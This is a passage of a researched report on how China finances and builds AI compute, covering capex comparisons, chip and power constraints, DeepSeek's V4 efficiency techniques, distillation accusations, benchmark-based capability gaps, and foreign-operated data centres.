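ByteDance's figures come from The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. They are the least certain in the table because the company is private and revises its plans at least every quarter. In the same month, 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動AI投資大加碼 今年資本支出將達9,300億元* (2026) reported a ByteDance budget of just over 200 billion yuan, or $30 billion. The estimate for Baidu comes from the same article. Alibaba's figure for 2026 is the difference between operating and free cash flow in its November results (Alibaba, 2026).

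Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) forecasts that Chinese internet and telecoms companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025 and 15–20% of the American level. The credit rating agency Moody's puts the 2026 capex of China's leading technology companies at $140–165 billion, up from about $65 billion in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms’ AI spending to trail US peers* (2026). By these figures, the four American companies in the table spent about six times as much as the Chinese ones in 2025 and about five times as much in 2026, but the dollar gap grew from roughly $340 billion to almost $600 billion.

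Capex also leaves out some of what Chinese companies pay for computing power. Tencent's free cash flow in the third quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but it would have been plus 16.9 billion without advance payments for compute, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). So Tencent prepaid 86 billion yuan ($13 billion), more than its capex for the quarter. Some of that money may be recorded as capex later, so adding the two amounts could count it twice.

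### Chips, profits or caution?

Tencent's accounts are the best evidence that chips were the main limit in 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, the company cut its capex by 24%, to 13 billion yuan, although it had 58.5 billion yuan of free cash flow and owed less than it held in cash (Tencent, 2025). It had told investors that a shortage of chips was holding back its cloud business. Chips then became easier to get, partly because SMIC was making more of them, and a year later Tencent's quarterly capex was 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times as much.

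By then money was also getting tight. Tencent had 13.7 billion yuan of net debt at the end of September, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* (2026). Alibaba's operations brought in 15.7 billion yuan ($2.3 billion) in the third quarter, and it spent more than three times that on capital expenditure. Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion that quarter.

A rough calculation shows how much of the spending gap comes from these smaller earnings. Suppose every company had spent all the cash it had in 2025. The Chinese companies would have added two amounts to their $65 billion of capex. One is the free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which Rhodium puts at 170 billion yuan. The other is whatever was left of ByteDance's $50 billion profit after its own capex. The American hyperscalers had $191 billion of free cash flow on top of their capex:

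China: $65 billion + $25 billion + $25 billion = $115 billion  
United States: $406 billion + $191 billion ≈ $600 billion

The American companies could have spent about five times as much as the Chinese companies could, which is close to the actual spending ratio in 2026. This estimate ignores borrowing and treats ByteDance's profit as cash. Still, it suggests that the Chinese companies' lower earnings explain most of the spending gap, and that the chip shortage is why they left about $50 billion unspent in 2025.

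The shortage also means that each dollar buys less computing power. Huawei's 950DT costs about $75,000 per H100e, versus roughly $16,000 for Nvidia's B300. Huawei's older 910C costs around $22,000, but it depends on foreign parts that are running out. If Chinese companies had American budgets but could only buy 950DTs, they would get about a fifth as much computing power as American companies.

Caution probably matters least of the three, though it does matter. Alibaba held 488 billion yuan ($73 billion) in cash and other liquid investments at the end of September, enough for more than two years of capex at the latest rate. It still aims to return to positive free cash flow. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, warned in March 2025 that American companies were investing too much, but by November its chief executive, Eddie Wu, saw no real risk of an AI bubble in the next three years, according to NDTV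 Profit's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*. Tencent expects its capex to stay near its present level through 2027 and fall from 2028. Its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that nobody knows when AI products will make a profit.

Chips may again become the tighter limit in 2027, because the November US rule restricts the large overseas chip rentals that Chinese developers used for training. Tencent expects the rule to slow its next model but not to hurt its cloud revenue much, because its cloud customers mostly need inference, which runs on Chinese chips. The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* quotes a Tencent executive as saying that the company's more efficient models need a "surprisingly limited number" of these chips.

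### Where the money comes from

Profits from older businesses still pay for much of the spending, as they do at Google, but those profits are shrinking or growing slowly. ByteDance's revenue rose by about 30% in the first half of 2026, but its profit fell to $20 billion, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Its net margin has fallen from 26% in 2023 to about 16.7%. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu was minus 16 billion yuan in the same half-year. Rhodium points out that these companies depend on Chinese households, which are spending cautiously. When households buy less, Alibaba's merchants have less reason to advertise.

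American hyperscalers have covered similar shortfalls by selling bonds. They raised a net $163 billion of debt in the first half of 2026. Chinese companies have borrowed from banks and sold shares instead. ByteDance recently borrowed about $30 billion from banks, reportedly its largest loan, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). Alibaba, whose share price has fallen by about 40% this year, launched a $10 billion share sale in August.

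Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, have no retail or advertising business. They raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) through stock market listings and private rounds, according to Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), which summarises Rhodium's report. Equity investment in the whole Chinese AI sector reached 282 billion yuan ($42 billion) by 21 August, just over half of what Anthropic raised in its listing.

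Hong Kong began to welcome new listings again in 2025, and investors could expect to sell their stakes. Zhipu and MiniMax are already listed, and Zhipu recently started raising another $5 billion in shares and convertible bonds. Moonshot has reportedly filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, and DeepSeek is preparing one, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026). The chip company CXMT raised $8.6 billion in its July listing in Shanghai, and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, filed confidentially for a listing in Hong Kong in November, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*.

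Investors are paying high prices for stakes in Chinese AI developers. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August, or 50 times its annualised revenue. DeepSeek is valued at 163 times its annualised revenue, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. For now, the Chinese developers can therefore raise a lot of money by selling small stakes. But DeepSeek's founder still says, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models" (Stan, 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). Logan Wright, a co-author of Rhodium's report, thinks the developers will depend heavily on a strong stock market, which China has not reliably had.

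State funds and related institutions provided about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. They provided 47% of investment in chips and servers, and banks, most of them also state-owned, provided another 14%. RAND's *China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion national fund for AI start-ups and subsidised computing for companies and researchers, but also finds that officials allocate chips wastefully. The third phase of the national semiconductor fund was invited to invest in DeepSeek, according to Caixin Global's *China’s tech sector catches AI funding fever* (2026). Rhodium nevertheless expects most state money to keep going to chips, which would leave AI developers to raise their own money.

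A much larger programme may be coming. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* describes a draft plan for a national network of data centres that would use at least 80% Chinese technology. State companies such as China Mobile would run most of the network, and long-term government bonds and state funds would pay for most of it. Officials had not confirmed the plan when Avcioglu (2026), in *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*, relayed the report in June. Spread over five years, the $295 billion would add $59 billion a year to the private companies' spending, which is a big increase but only about 7% of what American companies will spend in 2026. If the network has to use Chinese chips, it will also compete with the private companies for the limited output of Huawei and its rivals.

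ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* compares the state's role in AI with its earlier support for solar panels and electric cars, and warns that money is arriving faster than the AI industry can absorb it. More money allowed China to build more solar and electric car factories, but its AI chipmakers also need advanced memory and lithography machines, which they lack, so extra money may raise prices before it increases output.

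### Why the private investment figures mislead

Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1 (Lee, 2026, *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*). The Index counts money that investors put into privately held companies, so it excludes bank loans, much of the state's support, and what ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent spend from their own profits. ByteDance's capital expenditure alone was twice the $12.4 billion counted for China.

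The Index also leaves out the American hyperscalers' capex, so a fair correction has to add capex on both sides:

United States: $286 billion + $406 billion = $692 billion  
China: $12 billion + $65 billion = $77 billion

The ratio falls from 23 to about 9. This calculation counts some money twice, because start-ups spend part of what they raise on renting the hyperscalers' computers. The result is close to another Rhodium estimate, cited by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026), that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese companies did in 2025. The Stanford figures do reflect how little money start-ups had that year, but they predate the large inflow of capital in 2026.

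### What Chinese customers pay

In October 2026 Epoch AI found that six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. 张 (2026), in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, gives the annualised figures behind this:

| Company | Annualised AI revenue |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Zhipu | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
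| DeepSeek | $1 billion (Rhodium estimated $0.5 billion) |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| Anthropic | $65 billion |

Chinese developers have many users, but their subscriptions are cheaper than ChatGPT's. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million users a month. At MiniMax, about 6% of users paid in the first nine months of 2025, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT that year. MiniMax's video generator costs as little as 55 yuan ($8) and Zhipu's chatbot 79 yuan ($12), while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. MiniMax kept less than 5% of its consumer revenue after paying the direct costs of the service.

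Chinese developers also give away much of what they could sell. Most publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, so anyone with enough chips can run the model and charge for it. Zhipu released GLM 5.3 Flash this way on 26 August and offered it at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. A day later, 12 competitors were selling the same model, and by mid-September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Zhipu. Zhipu's share of the model's use there fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, although total use grew by 17%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek models.

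Business customers differ too. In 2025 Zhipu made 73.7% of its revenue from installing models on customers' own computers, often for government bodies, state companies and banks. That share fell to 13.5% in the first half of 2026. Installation was fairly profitable but needed staff for every new customer, so Zhipu could not expand it as easily as a shared online service. Anthropic, by contrast, sells the same Claude to software companies around the world at a high price.

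The 10% figure understates what the largest companies earn from AI, because for ByteDance and Alibaba it mostly covers selling access to models. Alibaba reported $1.8 billion of revenue from AI-related products in the second quarter, or about $7 billion at an annual rate. ByteDance also earns advertising revenue from makers of AI-generated short dramas, who at their peak spent around 120 million yuan a day on its platforms. The American side also leaves out Google and Microsoft.

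Chinese AI developers' revenue is growing fast from a low base. Zhipu's annualised revenue was only $74 million in January. The seven Chinese developers that Rhodium studied still earn less than 8% of what the country will spend on AI infrastructure this year. This gap affects small developers most. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

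### Can surplus electricity make up for weaker chips?

China has fewer problems with power than the United States, where shortages and local opposition have delayed several sites. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that Chinese companies routinely deliver 100-megawatt data centres in under 12 months, with few power constraints or public protests. Larger projects, such as Horinger, can take longer. China also adds several times as much generating capacity each year as the United States, although much of it is solar, which produces nothing at night. China's grid companies plan to invest over 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion) between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years. That is about $150 billion a year, slightly more than the country's AI capex in 2026.

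Everlyn and colleagues put China's data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026. China therefore has about 43% as much data-centre capacity as the United States, but only about a seventh as much AI compute by the customs count. Many of China's data centres were built for smaller customers and ordinary computing. Vacancy rates are high, and the country has room for more AI chips than it has.

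Supporters of the surplus-power argument say that China can run a larger number of inefficient chips. The published specifications that Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, collected show how much extra electricity this takes. The last column divides each chip's power by its 16-bit speed relative to an H100:

| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Watts | Watts per H100e |
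|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 700 | 700 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 440 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 376 | 400 | 1,050 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 700 | 920 |

A 910C needs about twice as much power as a B200 for the same arithmetic. With servers and networks included, the difference is somewhat larger: about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e at Horinger and 0.84 for Nvidia's GB200. At an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs:

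(2.1 − 0.84) kilowatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 11,000 kilowatt-hours a year  
11,000 × $0.06 ≈ $660 a year

Over five years that is $3,300 per H100e, or about 15% of the price of the 910Cs. Chinese companies can afford this, especially where local governments subsidise their power. But cheap electricity can't give them much of a cost advantage, because even free power would save only about $1,100 a year per H100e.

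The argument fails on the number of chips. Before cooling, the 880,000 H100e that Huawei may make in 2026 will need:

880,000 × 2.1 kilowatts ≈ 1.8 gigawatts

Nvidia's output this year will need about 19 gigawatts, based on 23 million H100e at 0.84 kilowatts each. China has another 20 gigawatts of data centres scheduled. Filling them with Huawei's Ascend chips would take about 9.5 million H100e, nearly 11 years of Huawei's production at this year's rate. Some of those data centres are not for AI, and cooling will use some of the electricity, but plenty of power would remain for chips.

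Surplus power would become much more valuable if Huawei solved its manufacturing problems. Epoch AI optimistically estimates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100e a year in 2030. Running one year's chips would require between 25 and 65 gigawatts, assuming each H100e needs between 2.1 kilowatts and the 3.6 kilowatts that Horinger's next building may need. That is at least as much as all of China's data centres have today, and few other countries could add it in a year. Until then, a power shortage in the United States would probably help China more than its own surplus does, because it could delay the use of Nvidia's chips.

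## DeepSeek and what can be done with less computing power

Chinese developers can also cope with the chip shortage by building models that need less computing power. DeepSeek, the best-known example, belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade and had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022. DeepSeek appears to have a small fraction of OpenAI's compute, yet most estimates put its models less than a year behind the best American ones. That makes it a good test of how closely capability follows computing power.

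### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Within a week its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in a single day. Much of the attention went to the training cost that DeepSeek had given for V3:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

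The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Some people suspected that DeepSeek had secretly used better ones. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) finds DeepSeek's claim that it used H800s credible, because many of V3's design choices make the most sense on chips with slow links.

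But the figure covers only the cost of renting chips for the final training run, not experiments, salaries, data or buying the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers, almost 300 times as much. That total overstates the cost of V3, because the same servers could also train other models.

### How V4 saves computing power

DeepSeek published a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and V4-Flash has 284 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, also called sparse models. A typical layer of V4-Pro contains 384 experts and selects six for each token (a word or part of a word), plus one more that processes every token. The model therefore uses only 49 billion parameters, or 3% of the total, for each token.

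This makes training much cheaper. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, so:

as built: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 1 × 10^25 operations  
with every parameter active: 6 × 1.6 trillion × 33 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

The first figure is a tenth of the 10^26 operations that Anthropic gave as the upper limit for most of its 2026 models. At 2024 rental prices, 10^25 operations would cost roughly $10 million to $17 million. The rule of thumb ignores some of the work, so these numbers are rough.

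V4 also uses less memory on long texts. A model uses all the earlier tokens to generate each new one, and it stores a record of every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the key-value cache, becomes very large at a million tokens. V4 shrinks it with two kinds of layer that alternate through the model. One kind merges the records of every four tokens into one and reads only the 1,024 merged records that seem most relevant. The other merges the records of every 128 tokens into one and reads all the merged records, about 7,800 for a million tokens. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens in full, because recent text usually matters most.

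With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs only 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache. The reductions are smaller for short texts. The smaller cache is particularly useful in China because it takes up less memory, and Chinese chipmakers can't get enough high-bandwidth memory.

DeepSeek also divides the experts into small groups, so that the chips can compute with one group while exchanging data for the next. In its tests on Nvidia and Ascend chips, this made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

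DeepSeek has since gone further in the same direction. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a new version of the smaller model with 552 billion parameters in its main network, almost twice as many as V4-Flash. It uses only 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, while V4-Flash uses 13 billion in both cases.

### Which chips DeepSeek uses

After failing to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, DeepSeek used them for some of V4's training, according to Reuters. But *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) points out that training has several stages and that Huawei didn't specify which one used its chips. The evidence doesn't show that DeepSeek used Ascends for pretraining, and Cunningham thinks the company still reserves Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

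The later stages of training would suit Ascends better than pretraining. Much of that work is generating and scoring many answers, which separate copies of the model can do on separate machines. In pretraining, the whole cluster has to exchange updates at every step, so one faulty chip can hold up thousands of others. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does about three times as much inference as Huawei's 950DT, but eight to ten times as much training.

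Chinese chips can nevertheless complete a run as large as V4-Pro's. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham calculates that this took about 10^25 operations and perhaps 33 days, and finds Meituan's account plausible. LongCat performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier. According to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*, people in the industry expect DeepSeek to start pretraining on 950DTs around the end of the year.

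Outsiders know little about how many chips DeepSeek has. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in 2026, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put its Huawei chips at about 16,000 and compared them to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells, or roughly 10,000 H100e. For its Nvidia chips, the best public figure is SemiAnalysis's estimate from early 2025 of 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s:

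10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 × 0.15) + (10,000 × 0.33) ≈ 28,000 H100e

That makes about 38,000 H100e in total. OpenAI used 1.74 million at the end of 2025, about 45 times as many. The true ratio could be smaller, because DeepSeek may have bought or rented more Nvidia chips since. The 20,000 H100s and H800s alone could have trained V4-Pro in about two weeks at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. DeepSeek therefore probably had enough chips for the final run, but the shortage affected everything else it wanted to do.

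DeepSeek now has money for more computing power. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company raised about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) in its latest round. OhmyNews reports that the largest part of the new funding will go to DeepSeek's own gigawatt-scale data centres. At the 2.1 kilowatts per H100e that Huawei's Horinger site uses, a gigawatt would power about 480,000 H100e before accounting for cooling. That is more than half of what Huawei will make in 2026, so DeepSeek may have more trouble getting chips than money.

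### Efficiency gains that rivals can copy

CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a developer can reach the same performance a year later with a third of the compute. DeepSeek has contributed real algorithmic advances. Researchers at American universities reproduced some of the results of R1, a model that some commentators dismissed as Chinese propaganda.

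DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American developers can use them. If a new technique halves the computing power a model needs, it does so for OpenAI as well, and OpenAI still has 45 times as many chips. American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's techniques and kept them secret. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that developers use such savings to train more capable models, so better algorithms don't reduce their demand for chips.

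Sparse designs have the same weakness as a way of catching up, since anyone can build them. They also save arithmetic but not memory, because the chips have to hold every expert in case a token needs it. V4-Pro stores most of its parameters in 4 bits, or half a byte, each:

1.6 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 800 gigabytes

That would fill the memory of three Nvidia B300s or six Huawei 950DTs, not counting the cache. Sparse models therefore help Chinese developers compensate for their chips' slower arithmetic, but the models still need plenty of fast memory.

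### How much does distillation contribute?

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer benefit from computing that somebody else paid for. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a 2024 experiment at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and made 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

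On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies believe that the companies have extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

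Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US Commerce Department in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. They are right that the technique is common and legal. DeepSeek even distils its own models. For V4, it trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. But the officials' defence doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

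The exchanges that Anthropic found contain little text compared with a model's pretraining data. If they averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the 33 trillion used to train V4-Pro. They can still be valuable, because developers can use such answers in the later stages of training, where a few thousand good examples may noticeably improve a model, as the Shanghai researchers hoped theirs would.

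Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers a lot of work on particular skills, such as coding. It can't explain why V4 is so cheap to run, because developers can't learn how to compress a cache from Claude's answers. A developer that relies on distillation also has to wait for someone else to build a stronger model. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of companies that build on distillation may not last as American firms get better at blocking it.

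### How far Chinese models trail

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail US ones range from weeks to most of a year. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, while CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, uses a different method. The shortest estimate is for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Ryan Fedasiuk of AEI argued then that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, was more cautious.

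| Source | What it compares | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro's reasoning, April 2026 | 3–6 months |
| CAISI | V4-Pro on nine tests, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Interconnects | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Perhaps 3–5 months |
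| Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce | Kimi K3, July 2026 | A couple of weeks |

The second row is about open-weight models, but the strongest of these were Chinese. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 three days later. The index's frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so the difference comes to:

(158.2 − 151.6) ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6 months

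Measured from the first American model to beat K2.6's score, Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the gap is five months. Neither number is precise, because K2.6's true score could plausibly lie anywhere from 148 to 159, a range equal to about nine months of progress.

CAISI (2026) found a larger gap for V4-Pro. It estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and scored V4-Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

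These are some of the scores behind that result:

| Test | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
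| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4-Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI considered most comparable, on five of seven tests. In 2025, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models behind on cost as well as performance.

Kimi K3's results are just as mixed. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in website coding tests by Arena, a site that ranks models. It came third, behind those two, on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) counted 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, and K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But K3 wasn't much cheaper to use, at an average of $0.94 per task against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol,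 as measured by Artificial Analysis (2026).

K3 was far behind the best American models in hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it on 41 weaknesses in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

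### Why the tests disagree

Some tests have become so easy that they no longer separate the best models. When three models all score about 95% in a mathematics competition, the result is very little help in predicting which could solve a much harder problem.

Developers also choose which results to publish, and they can train their models for well-known tests. On the results DeepSeek selected, V4-Pro looked about as capable as American models that were two months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that no developer could have seen, such as PortBench. The gap was widest on several of these. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in showing that its chip controls work, but CAISI did reproduce DeepSeek's published score on the science questions.

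Less computing power also hurts some abilities more than others. DeepSeek's two V4 models show this well, because the same company built them with much the same methods. V4-Flash took about a quarter as much computing to train as V4-Pro. With both at their highest reasoning effort, they scored:

| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (HMMT 2026) | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| Tasks at a computer's command line (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 56.9% | 67.9% |
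| Factual knowledge (SimpleQA-Verified) | 34.1% | 57.9% |

A smaller model can make up for some of its size by reasoning longer, but it has to look up facts that it never stored. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, V4.1-Flash scored 36.8 without tools and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3. With web search and the ability to run code, V4.1-Flash scored 63.9 and Opus 5 scored 63.6, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. V4.1-Flash also beat Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on two tests of agents that carry out tasks at a computer. Neither Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest American model by November, so the results don't show that DeepSeek has reached the frontier.

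Distillation might also explain some of the unevenness. The Decoder suggests it as a reason for K3's weakness in hacking. American companies' safeguards block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so there may be few answers about hacking to copy.

Release dates can make the gap between US and Chinese models look shorter than it is. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* (2026) argues that Anthropic was already using a stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, while Moonshot probably released K2.6 within weeks of finishing it. The commenter puts the real gap at about six months instead of two.

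A lag of around eight months for V4-Pro is still much shorter than DeepSeek's compute would suggest. The Epoch AI estimates that CSIS cites have compute growing 4.6 times a year and algorithms improving threefold, which multiplies to 13.8. Suppose that DeepSeek had one forty-fifth of OpenAI's compute and equally good algorithms. It would then be where OpenAI was about 17 months earlier:

13.8^(17/12) ≈ 41  
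13.8^(8/12) ≈ 6

One would expect an eight-month lag from a developer with a sixth of OpenAI's compute. Some of the difference between that share and DeepSeek's known compute arises because OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025. DeepSeek's efficiency, distillation and any chips that outsiders don't know about could account for the rest. Capability follows compute, but loosely enough that a developer with far fewer chips can stay within a year of the leaders.

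### What a shortage of chips still costs

A developer with few chips can't try as many ideas. Cunningham estimates that the final training run may take a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model, and experiments take much of the rest. To develop a model like K3 mainly on Chinese hardware, a laboratory would need 50,000 to 100,000 chips of Huawei's 950 class for much of a year. The final run alone would take about 49 days on 50,000 950DTs, compared with five days on as many GB300s, so every mistake would waste more time.

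DeepSeek also has trouble serving everyone who wants its models. In the second week of November, V4.1-Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens through the marketplace OpenRouter, or 8.5 trillion a day, four times as many as two months earlier. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could realistically process 11 trillion to 17 trillion a day with the older V4-Flash. Other companies serve part of the OpenRouter traffic, but DeepSeek also has its own app and business customers. On 16 November it limited the length of free users' conversations and their daily use, and gave priority to paying customers.

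Other developers have similar problems. When DeepSeek tested V4, it had to leave out some results for Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 because their services were too busy to respond. It also left GPT-5.4 out of the tests on very long texts because OpenAI's service failed to answer many of its requests.

A shortage of chips can also make a model's answers worse, because models do better when they use more computing power on each answer. V4-Pro scored 7.7% on Humanity's Last Exam when it answered immediately and 37.7% at its highest reasoning effort. A company without enough chips has to limit how much reasoning its models do, so its users may not get the performance shown in the published scores.

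## The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India as hosts of foreign-owned computing power

DeepSeek has engineers who can build strong models but not enough chips. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are in nearly the opposite position, with money, electricity and US permission to buy Nvidia's best chips, but few developers of their own. India attracts American data centres with its customers and engineers. A government that hosts a data centre can sell it electricity, tax it and apply local law to it, but has much less say over what the computers do if foreign companies run them and supply the chips.

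### Whose law applies to a data centre

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to find out who runs data centres outside the United States. They asked the AI search tool Perplexity the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries, checked the results by hand and searched further where Perplexity found nothing clear. By the third quarter of 2024 they had identified 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of investment. They tried to identify each project's operator, the company that runs the site or sells cloud services from it.

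American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the investment. Among projects described as being for AI, their shares were 27% and 56%. Companies from the host country operated only 11% of the total investment. For 36% of it, the researchers found no operator at all, so the American share of the part they could assign was:

48% ÷ (100% − 36%) = 75%

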